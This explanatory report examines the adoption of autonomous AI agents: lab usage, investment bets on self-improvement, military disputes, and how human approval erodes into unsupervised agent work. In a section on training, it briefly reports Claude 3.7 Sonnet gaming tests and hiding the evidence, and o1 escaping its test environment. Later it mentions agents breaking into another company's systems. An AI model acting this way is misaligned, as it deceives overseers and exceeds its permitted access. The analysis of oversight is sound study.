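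Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Shahidi and colleagues predicted such demand for tasks too tedious to be worth a person's time.

Claude can also run a research project within limits that people set. In one experiment, a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves,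 but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Models are weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher's decision had sent a session off course, showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model from five months earlier scored 51%. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time. If both rates held in ordinary work, more than two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to send sessions off course for the best model to win most comparisons.

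OpenAI's researchers also use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and OpenAI reports that their usage is growing faster than other teams'. People still judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company wants to automate research partly because an automated researcher could also work on safety, but it says rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue.

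#### How much has AI sped up Google's research?

Google is more cautious about the overall effect. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end, and that people were still involved in the parts AI was automating.

AI wrote over 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Around 75% of code changes had heavy AI involvement, a share that rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute to the work.

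The 88% measures how often people are involved, but not how much work they do. Suppose every change used to take an engineer the same amount of time. If 12% of changes now took no time and the rest took as long as before, engineers could complete only 1.14 times as many changes. If the time spent on the other 88% also fell by half, they could complete almost 2.3 times as many.

In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. In the interview, the term covered AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, though it can also mean an AI that designs its own successor without people. AI can help in this way without making the whole research process much faster, so his statement doesn't have to contradict the October report. A company also has a reason to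 sound calm in a safety report and ambitious in an interview about its progress, especially after a bad year. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic and had missed three release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that observers disagree about what AI's growing role in research means. Some see it as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

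All three companies sell agents, so their figures are partly advertising. But a lab that gave its core work to agents that didn't help would fall behind its rivals, so the labs' own use of agents is better evidence of demand than a customer's pilot project. So far the labs have mostly delegated execution. Their staff choose the goals and leave the method to the agent, as other programmers do. An agent could also improve AI models without being able to book flights or negotiate a lease, although Anthropic expects that a system able to automate AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science.

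#### Do the labs want this themselves?

Some Anthropic employees have mixed feelings. One wrote that on days when everything works well, it is hard not to think "nothing I do matters". Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other. They now ask Claude instead, because it is faster and they owe nothing in return.

Anthropic's official position partly resembles the reluctant-buyers reading. The company thinks slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but it argues that pausing alone would mainly change which company was in front.

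Anthropic also warns that a company that secretly continued while others paused could take the lead. If so, the labs' situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a coordination failure, and trusting each other's promises wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's own promise to pause is weak evidence of what it would do, because nobody can yet verify a pause, so the company risks nothing by offering one.

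New companies are also entering the field. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and several other top researchers are leaving to start Discovery Loop, which aims to accelerate and eventually automate machine-learning research. A pact among today's leading labs would also have to cover founders like these.

### What are investors paying for?

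Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's spending on data centres as a bet on self-improving AI. At a summit at UC Berkeley, he called recursive self-improvement "a key component of the AI investment thesis", according to The Next Web. He admitted that current revenue can't justify the spending and warned of a possible "air pocket". Efrati first reported the remarks in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026.

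Such a bet can be rational even if few people want today's agents. Suppose a company spends $200 billion for a 10% chance of building AI that earns it $3 trillion, and gets nothing otherwise. The expected return is $300 billion, so the investment is worthwhile for anyone who can afford to lose the money. If the chance is only 5%, the expected return is $150 billion and the company should not invest. Nobody knows the real probability, so how much companies build depends heavily on investors' hopes.

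Investors betting on self-improving AI are funding agents that do AI research. A survey in which most people refuse to let an agent buy their groceries gives these investors little reason to stop. They would have a better reason if the labs' own research failed to speed up, or if lenders lost patience before the research sped up.

Consumer agents are harder to finance. In the sceptical essay *On AI agents*, Karpf accepts that many people would love a digital butler to plan a child's birthday party, but asks who would pay for it. He points out that researchers promised software agents in the early 1990s and people got algorithmic feeds instead. Facebook's personalised feed keeps users on Facebook, and Amazon's recommendations sell more products. In his view these are "digital sales associates", because companies earned more by selling to users than by serving them. He expects consumer agents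 to become a luxury good or to make money from users' data. Meanwhile, he argues, they serve to excite the public and investors.

In a comment under the essay, a reader suggests that the agent's supplier could also earn income by taking a percentage of everything the agent buys. At 5%, the supplier would earn $30 from a $600 party and $45 from a $900 one. It would gain when the agent chose the more expensive cake, which supports Karpf's point about sales associates.

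His argument is strongest for households. Someone who saves four hours a month and values each at $15 will pay at most $60 for an agent. A company that saves 40 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour can pay up to $4,000. Employers therefore solve the revenue problem for coding agents. The labs also use their own agents heavily, which is hard to explain if agents exist mainly to raise share prices. But companies that have spent heavily on AI still have a reason to put it into products people already own, whether or not they asked for it.

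### The "agentic OS"

In November 2025, Pavan Davuluri, who runs Microsoft's Windows division, posted on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning an operating system built around AI agents. He was promoting Ignite, a Microsoft conference for business customers and developers. Windows Central's *Windows president says platform is "evolving into an agentic OS"* found that most of the replies were negative, including one that read "Bro, straight up, nobody wants this".

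The replies are poor evidence about agents in particular. Many people were already angry about updates that broke things, compulsory Microsoft accounts, and constant prompts to use Microsoft's file storage (OneDrive) and AI assistant (Copilot). Some wanted Microsoft to fix Windows before adding anything. Windows Central doubts that the critics were a small minority, because readers reacted similarly to other coverage. But people who comment on news about operating systems are not typical users, and they were judging an announcement without having tried the product.

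Windows Central's *You won*, citing unnamed people familiar with Microsoft's plans, reports that the company responded by putting the Copilot features in Notepad and Paint under review and pausing work on further Copilot buttons in the apps that come with Windows. It also reports that Microsoft concluded Recall had failed in its current form and was looking for ways to change it without abandoning it. Recall records what appears on a computer's screen so that the user can search it later. Microsoft had already delayed it by a year to address security and privacy flaws.

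Microsoft made AI less prominent in Windows but did not drop agents. It continued work as planned on Agentic Workspace, which gives agents a place to run inside Windows, and on the tools that let other developers build AI into their Windows programs.

Microsoft had little to lose by giving up a button in Notepad that annoyed people every day and probably earned very little. The underlying software is invisible to most users and could matter a great deal if agents become popular. Windows users also have limited power over Microsoft, because most get the system with their computer and switching to another means replacing programs and habits.

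Microsoft can put an agent on every PC, but people may not use it. The Windows episode is good evidence that a supplier will build agents before users ask for them. Showing that the strategy succeeds would require figures on how many people give those agents tasks.

### Why do armed forces want systems that act alone?

Armed forces sometimes have to respond faster than a person can decide. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship will reach it in about 36 seconds. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched on its automatic mode.

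In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so manufacturers have built drones that can fly the last stretch alone towards a target the pilot has chosen. Both sides also use drones that trail a long optical fibre, which jammers can't block. The fibre keeps the pilot in control, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. Soldiers want a drone that reaches its target, and they will accept a human pilot or an autonomous system, depending on which works better.

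These weapons are autonomous but narrow, like trading programs. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the use of a general model, Claude. The department wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

In February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop the exceptions. He argued that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence and offered to help with research on reliability. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal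 judge in California sided with the company that month in a preliminary ruling. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure while the case continued.

Officials said they had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, and objected to a supplier setting the terms, so the dispute doesn't prove that the department was about to give Claude control of weapons. But a government that wants to keep that option open, and will punish a company for closing it, can put more pressure on the company than any consumer can.

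One developer's refusal also has limited effect if another will take the contract. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, although it said this agreement included limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons too. Employees can also object, and Fortune describes a very public fight between Google DeepMind and its staff over defence contracts. Their opposition is a problem for a company that competes for a small number of researchers, but a government can look for a supplier whose staff object less.

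### Does training produce agents by itself?

Developers may also build AIs with more agency than they intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as developers train them to be more effective. Developers reward results rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to those results.

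Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one wrong 10% of the time. If any uncorrected mistake ruins the task, the model succeeds 12% of the time. If it learns to notice and fix four out of five mistakes, it succeeds 67% of the time. Training that rewards only finished tasks will therefore favour a model that checks its work, looks for another route when one is blocked and keeps going, even if nobody asks for persistence. A persistent model may also be harder to stop when it has misunderstood what its user wants.

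Yudkowsky and Soares's site gives examples of AI models taking initiative that nobody requested. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or changing the tests, and users reported that it hid the evidence. OpenAI's o1 model escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Claude's cheating is good evidence that training can produce behaviour that neither developers nor customers want. It is weaker evidence of growing drive, because returning an expected answer takes less planning than solving the problem. The o1 case supports the argument better, since the model got past an obstacle in a way its testers hadn't intended. But it was working on the task they had given it, which is far from adopting a long-term goal of its own.

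Companies are also trying to build agents, which makes it hard to tell whether autonomy is a by-product of training or intended. The same page quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicting in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft, xAI and Google were all promoting agents. It also says that users want agents and investors are excited about them. For a cleaner test, researchers could train one model on hard problems that require no actions, such as mathematics, and a similar model on easy ones. They could then give both the same tools and count how often each took steps that the user hadn't requested.

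One reply is that developers can choose bounded designs, as Drexler recommended, even if they can't fully control what a model learns. For example, a company can give a coding agent two hours, access to one folder and no internet connection. The software around the model enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model behaving well, but they do have to be secure. Developers can also train a model to stop and ask, as Anthropic does with Claude, or give the same model less autonomy in one product than in another.

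Bounded designs are a response to the claim that agency is unavoidable, but a developer still has to want them. The companion site argues that longer tasks require more initiative, so tight limits could make a model less useful for the work customers will pay most for. How much usefulness it loses depends on how the developer sets the limits. A model could divide a week's work into 20 parts and wait for approval after each. If every approval took an hour, the job would take 20 hours longer. A law firm might accept that delay for a merger contract, but a lab racing to finish its next model probably wouldn't.

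## Does human approval last once agents are in use?

A firm that requires human approval for its AI agent's actions may find a year or two later that the agent is acting alone, although nobody decided that it should. Suppose a manager has to approve every order from a purchasing agent. In the first month she reads each one. By the sixth, she has seen thousands of good orders and approves most new ones without reading them. The firm notices that she rejects almost nothing and asks her to check only one order in fifty, though she remains responsible for all of them.

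If this is what usually happens, people's insistence on approval today is a poor guide to how much autonomy agents will have in a few years.

### How do approvals become routine?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the design of current agents weakens human oversight. Products come with instructions to check an agent's work but give people almost no means of doing it well, and long use of automation erodes the skills that checking requires. The technology adviser Mark Neely discusses this "approval fatigue" in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)* (2026). He traces the idea to Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that better automation leaves operators with less practice for when it fails.

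Users may approve nearly every request because they have stopped reading them or because nearly all the requests are fine. Claude Code users approved nearly all permission requests, and either explanation would fit. A firm's own records can be ambiguous in the same way. A manager will reject one order in a thousand if the agent gets 2% of orders wrong and she catches one mistake in twenty, or if the agent gets one order in a thousand wrong and she catches every mistake. A director who sees only the rejection rate can't tell an excellent agent from an inattentive manager, and in both cases the approval step looks like a waste of money.

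The volume of work also makes careful reading harder. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in the company's Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Neely points out that this figure includes waits that occur because someone has gone home for the night.

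Anthropic's staff have responded by building tools to monitor their agents. Neely reports that the share of agent sessions spent on such "meta-work", which includes managing other agents and checking output, rose from 10% to 22% in six months. Staff can supervise agents without approving each action, much as experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often as they turn off approval. But they will catch some mistakes only after the agent has made them.

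### Why is a reliable agent expensive to supervise?

In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described what they call the human-AI contracting paradox: as AI gets more reliable, it becomes more expensive to motivate people to check it. An employer can't see how carefully someone checks, only whether the final result was right, and with a good agent the result is usually right even if nobody checked. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument, and *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the mathematics.

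Suppose a careful check costs the manager $2 worth of effort and catches every mistake. The firm pays her a bonus for each order that turns out to be correct. If she skips the check, she loses the bonus only when the agent has made a mistake, so checking is worth her while only if

bonus ≥ c / p

where c is what the effort costs her and p is the agent's error rate. The table shows what this means if each mistake costs the firm $5,000.

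| Agent's error rate | Average loss that a check prevents | Cost of the effort | Bonus needed per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $2 | $20 |
| 1% | $50 | $2 | $200 |
| 0.1% | $5 | $2 | $2,000 |

In every row, a check prevents more than $2 of losses, so checking is worth doing. But once the error rate falls below 2%, the bonus costs the firm more than it saves. The break-even rule uses a fixed price for supervision, but here attentive supervision becomes more expensive as the agent improves.

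Wharton lists three ways a rational firm might respond. It can delay or limit its use of advanced AI, let the AI act alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. Only the second leads to more autonomy. A firm can also keep paying reviewers an ordinary salary even though they don't really check anything, which probably takes the least effort.

The example assumes that the firm cannot fine the manager. If the agent's error rate were 1% and she lost $200 for each mistake she missed, she would have the same reason to check, and the firm would only have to compensate her for $2 of effort. Few employees would accept such a contract, but a doctor who signs carelessly can lose a licence, and many people take pride in their work. The paradox is therefore most convincing for people who review large numbers of small tasks for piece rates. Pride may not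 be enough elsewhere, since attention can lapse even when someone wants to concentrate.

More complicated bonuses don't solve the problem. Yin and colleagues prove that under any rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the agent's error rate approaches zero, though it may grow more slowly than in the table. Their solution is to plant mistakes and pay people for catching them. If the firm plants a mistake in 5% of orders and pays $40 for each one the manager corrects, checking earns her an average of $2 per order however good the agent is. This works only if the firm knows the right answers in advance and the planted mistakes look like real ones.

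*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an experimental study, found that misaligned incentives were a key cause of overreliance on AI. When bonuses varied with how much human judgment was likely to add, people working with AI got better results but completed fewer tasks. A firm can use such bonuses to make people more attentive, but it gives up some of the speed it wanted from the AI.

Another option is to stop asking people to check everything. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when an AI made a confident prediction. The best policy in their study let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the uncertain ones. Also showing people the AI's predictions added a negligible benefit. The policy works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, because nobody would see its confident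 mistakes. Under this policy, a firm trying to use human attention well would deliberately remove human approval from many decisions.

### What does a firm lose when it checks only a sample?

Utah has planned to move from having a physician approve every prescription an AI issues to having one check a sample. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

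Each stage protects patients less directly. A person who must approve each prescription can stop a bad one before the patient gets it. Someone who reviews prescriptions later can correct a bad one, perhaps after the patient has started the treatment. Checking only a sample does nothing for most individual patients, but it can reveal that the AI keeps making the same mistake.

The early stages can show that the AI is not often wrong, but they can't show that mistakes are very rare. If the physician found no mistakes in the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without a mistake, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, where most mistakes probably do little lasting harm, but it is far from good enough for a drug that can kill.

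The weekly sample finds common errors much faster than rare ones. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and a software update causes the AI to get a fifth of all prescriptions wrong, the next sample has a 99% chance of including a mistake. If the AI gets 1% wrong, the chance is only 18%, and the physician would need five or six weeks on average to find a mistake. At 0.1%, it would take about a year.

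Utah approved the pilot's schedule before the first prescription, so the pilot is a poor example of autonomy that nobody chose. But the schedule is based on the assumption that human approval is temporary. If the pilot reveals mistakes that only a physician reading every case would catch, other fields could keep human approval longer. The pilot so far covers one condition and a few low-risk treatments, so its results will provide little evidence about agents with broader powers.

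### Does the person who signs still make the decision?

Even someone who reads everything may end up approving the agent's judgment instead of using their own. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the technical work while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret the evidence. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*).

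Each analyst spent about an hour working with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advice service, and the board would expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3% to 4%. To reach a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, a virtual coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing or concealing results, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

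Analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. This is as if the agent had settled 72% of the choices and the analysts had made the rest independently. The table gives the results for each choice, from 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| What the analyst had to choose | The two options | Followed the agent |
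|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal, or large farms count for more | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time, or compare farms directly with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Scope | The effect on farms that signed up, or on all members | 81% |

Many analysts probably had no opinion of their own for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 38 cases the analyst had already stated a preference, but 60% of those the agent contradicted switched sides, compared with 6% of those it agreed with. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's objections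 to two parts of it. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that experience, education and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how much the agent influenced people.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended expanding the service, compared with 36% when it opposed expansion, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a person can make the final decision freely after the agent has already determined most of what that decision depends on.

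Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. These answers are weaker evidence of self-deception than they may seem, because the survey asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and someone persuaded by a statistical argument would naturally give the argument rather than its source. Herdağdelen and colleagues also found that participants remembered most of their decisions accurately.

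The trial shows that an expert's signature can be poor evidence of independent judgment. It doesn't show that experts will approve bad work, because neither option was wrong. Using the agent may have improved the analysis. According to 新智元, only 3 of the 50 people who used it made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without it. But this comparison is weak, because the 11 were a very small group who had chosen to work without AI.

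The conditions also favoured deference. The researchers told the agent to argue for a randomly chosen side, which developers of ordinary agents don't usually do. The participants were new to agriculture, nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis, and no real farm depended on their advice. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, and a one-hour task can't show whether people become less attentive over several months. Yet agents favour some options even without being assigned a side. When the researchers assigned none, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If hundreds of analysts used the same model, their signatures could look like hundreds of independent opinions but mostly reflect one model's tendencies.

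Medical evidence gives a better idea of what happens when the AI is wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared unaided clinicians with clinicians who saw an AI's list of treatments to consider. When the list was poor, 17.8% of the clinicians who saw it chose a treatment on it, compared with 1.8% of unaided clinicians. More than four in five of those who saw the poor list still chose something else, so clinicians were a real but imperfect safeguard. Good lists raised the share from 29.7% to 57.2%. The two increases did not differ significantly, but there were only three cases with each kind of advice.

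### Are companies taking approval back?

Many companies that had planned to remove human approval seem to have changed their minds in the summer of 2026, which suggests that approval does not always fade. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. VentureBeat asked organisations whether they let agents change live software without human review if the changes passed automated tests, or were building systems to allow this within a year. Among organisations that used autonomous agents, the share that said yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

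The two samples are only roughly comparable, because each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members rather than following the same companies. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August one. That doesn't explain the fall, because the share of this group who said yes also fell, from 88% to 61%. Chance is also an unlikely explanation if the July sample was about as large as the August one, which included about 118 people whose organisations used agents. But VentureBeat may have reached more cautious readers in August.

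An earlier survey also gives reason to doubt the size of the change. In June, 66% of 157 respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards them, according to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*. Machine Learning Times reports that only one in twenty fully trusted automated tests. A month later that share had nearly tripled, although just as many companies had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer (VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*). Companies are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the July sample may have been unusually optimistic.

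Caution still seems to have grown between June and August. The 66% appears to include organisations without autonomous agents, and the August figure counting them too is 47%. The August survey was VentureBeat's latest when Plumb wrote in October, so it is too early to tell whether the change lasted.

Failures may have made companies more careful. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen one pass and then cause a failure that affected customers. Plumb warns that the survey doesn't establish a cause. In July, VentureBeat had found that companies with such failures were the most likely to remove people from the process. Heavy users of agents probably have more failures and also more reason to automate, so that comparison doesn't show that failures lead companies to remove people. In both months, about 30% of respondents expected human review to be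 their fastest-growing investment in reliability.

Companies still kept people involved in most agents' work at the time of these surveys. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 68% of the agents it studied ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. A step limit holds even when reviewers get bored, but developers can easily raise it. These figures are a year old, and agents have since become much better at long tasks.

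VentureBeat's figures also cover only whether a company has a review step, not how well people review. The 42% who expect to keep human review could include attentive engineers as well as people who approve everything within seconds. Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes as a way to pay reviewers for attention, and companies could also use planted mistakes to measure it. If a company planted a hundred and its reviewers caught eight, it would know that its agents were already working almost unsupervised.

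## Which conditions predict whether autonomous agents will be used?

Many companies became more cautious about unsupervised agents in the summer of 2026, and nobody yet knows whether that will last. Earlier technologies offer some guidance because they differed in six ways that seem to have affected how far they spread. Each difference can serve as a yes-or-no test.

| Condition | Answer yes if |
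|---|---|
| A lone adopter gains much | Someone who adopted the technology while rivals didn't would come out clearly ahead, after costs, over the period they normally plan for |
| Rivals lie outside any shared rule | At least one serious rival is free to adopt it |
| The adopter captures the value | The adopter keeps at least half of the benefit during the first few years |
| Harms fall on others | Other people bear more than half of the losses it causes |
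| Use is hard to detect | An inspector couldn't establish within a few months whether someone was using it |
| Adoption can proceed in small steps | Someone can start with a cheap version that is already useful, then expand without asking permission |

The thresholds are arbitrary, but without them someone who already knows how a case turned out could adjust every answer to fit. How much a user gains from a technology is also different from what share of its total benefit the user keeps. A trading firm that is first to trade on an out-of-date price creates almost no benefit for anyone else and keeps all the profit, whereas a country that cooled the planet would create an enormous benefit and keep about 1% of it.

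### How well do the conditions fit the historical cases?

| Case | Lone gain | Free rivals | Captures value | Harms others | Hard to detect | Small steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Spread |
| Hybrid maize | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Spread |
| Engines in correspondence chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spread |
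| Engines in tournament halls | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Held back |
| Lifts without attendants, after 1950 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Spread slowly |
| Picturephone | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
| Airliners with fewer pilots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Held back so far |
| Geoengineering | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Held back |
| Nuclear power, United States | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Held back |
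| Nuclear power, France | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Spread |
| Human challenge trials | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Stayed rare |

The technology spread in all four cases where a lone adopter gained a lot and rivals were free to follow. It stalled in six of the other seven. The exception is France, which built dozens of reactors even though its state electricity company had no competitors.

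French nuclear power and airliners with fewer pilots match on all six conditions but had opposite outcomes, so these conditions alone can't predict both. The missing factor may be who gives permission. The French government wanted the plants and could approve them itself. European aviation regulators gain nothing when an airline saves a pilot's salary, but they would take much of the blame for a crash.

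The Picturephone is also an awkward case, because the answers can change when prices fall. It stalled, but video calling became common once people could try it for free on devices they already owned, which changed the last answer from no to yes.

Harm to others is a poor predictor of whether a technology will be used, because it was present in ten of the 11 cases. The cases differed in whether the people at risk could do anything about it. Residents near a planned reactor could protest and vote, and review boards could refuse a trial on volunteers' behalf, but ordinary investors had no such power over trading firms. An externality can make people adopt a technology too widely, but it doesn't give them a reason to start using it.

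The difficulty of detecting use mattered only where someone was trying to enforce a limit on it. It mattered in chess, but not in high-speed trading, which the exchanges could see as it spread.

### What can 11 cases show?

If coin flips had decided the outcomes, a rule fixed in advance would match at least ten of the 11 about once in 170 tries. The six conditions can form 63 rules of the type "it spreads if all of these hold", but those rules make only eight different sets of predictions about these cases. The chance that any of them would match at least ten outcomes is therefore under 5%.

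The conditions come from the same cases they are supposed to explain, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if someone had written down the conditions, and judged whether each case met them, before knowing the outcomes. Some of those judgments could also go the other way. For example, at the low end of the cost estimates, a large country acting alone might gain about $9 billion a year from geoengineering. If that answer changed to yes, geoengineering would become a second case that doesn't fit.

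The cases are not a fair sample either, because dramatic races and bans are easier to remember than products that sold moderately well. The two chess cases have a lot in common, as do the two nuclear ones, so there are fewer than 11 independent tests. The answers for lone gain and value capture are the same in every row, so it is impossible to tell which of the two matters.

Either outcome can look inevitable in hindsight. Eisikovits (2024) argues in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that people said smartphones were here to stay in children's lives until American school districts began banning them over concerns about attention and mental health. The six conditions weren't drawn up using phones in schools, so this case is a small independent test of them. A school ban covers every pupil in the building and teachers can see who breaks it, so the conditions correctly predict that it could work.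 Eisikovits also doubted that AI made firms more productive, but he relied on a report from July 2024, well before coding agents became common.

AI may differ from all of these technologies in important ways. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a retitled version of the essay on technological temptations, Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and doubts that a research taboo would work, because so many people have already built careers in AI. With most earlier technologies, risk grew with the amount built, so two reactors were about twice as worrying as one. If a single AI system could do global damage, limits as effective as nuclear regulation would not be enough.

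### What is slowing agents now?

Current laws, commercial decisions and public attitudes can slow the adoption of autonomous agents by changing some of these conditions. For example, liability can make careless use less profitable, and a binding law can hold rivals to the same rule.

#### Liability and regulation

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new product liability directive into national law. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive treats software as a product and a company that develops an AI agent, or sells one under its own brand, as a manufacturer. If a defect injures someone, causes psychological harm or destroys personal data, the company has to pay even if it wasn't at fault, and it can't use a contract to avoid paying the victim. The directive doesn't cover lost money.

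Suppose a shopping agent books a $900 nonrefundable flight for the wrong date one time in 100. The customer loses an average of $9 per booking, so it is worth spending a minute checking each one. If the seller had to refund mistakes, the customer would have little reason to check. The seller would bear the $9 average loss instead, giving it a reason to improve the agent or make it ask before booking. Stricter liability could therefore increase demand for autonomous agents while making companies more careful about supplying them.

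The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for a new law and the centre-right said Europe needed less regulation. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) points out that such incidents raise the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a company has sold anything.

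The EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Rules that make companies disclose when people are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026, when authorities also began enforcing the Act (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). These disclosure rules don't stop an agent from acting alone.

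The United States relies mostly on voluntary commitments. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, but it was not law in July, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) reports that a June executive order led to voluntary federal reviews of the most advanced models, and it asks the president to release the review rules, which the government had not published by September.

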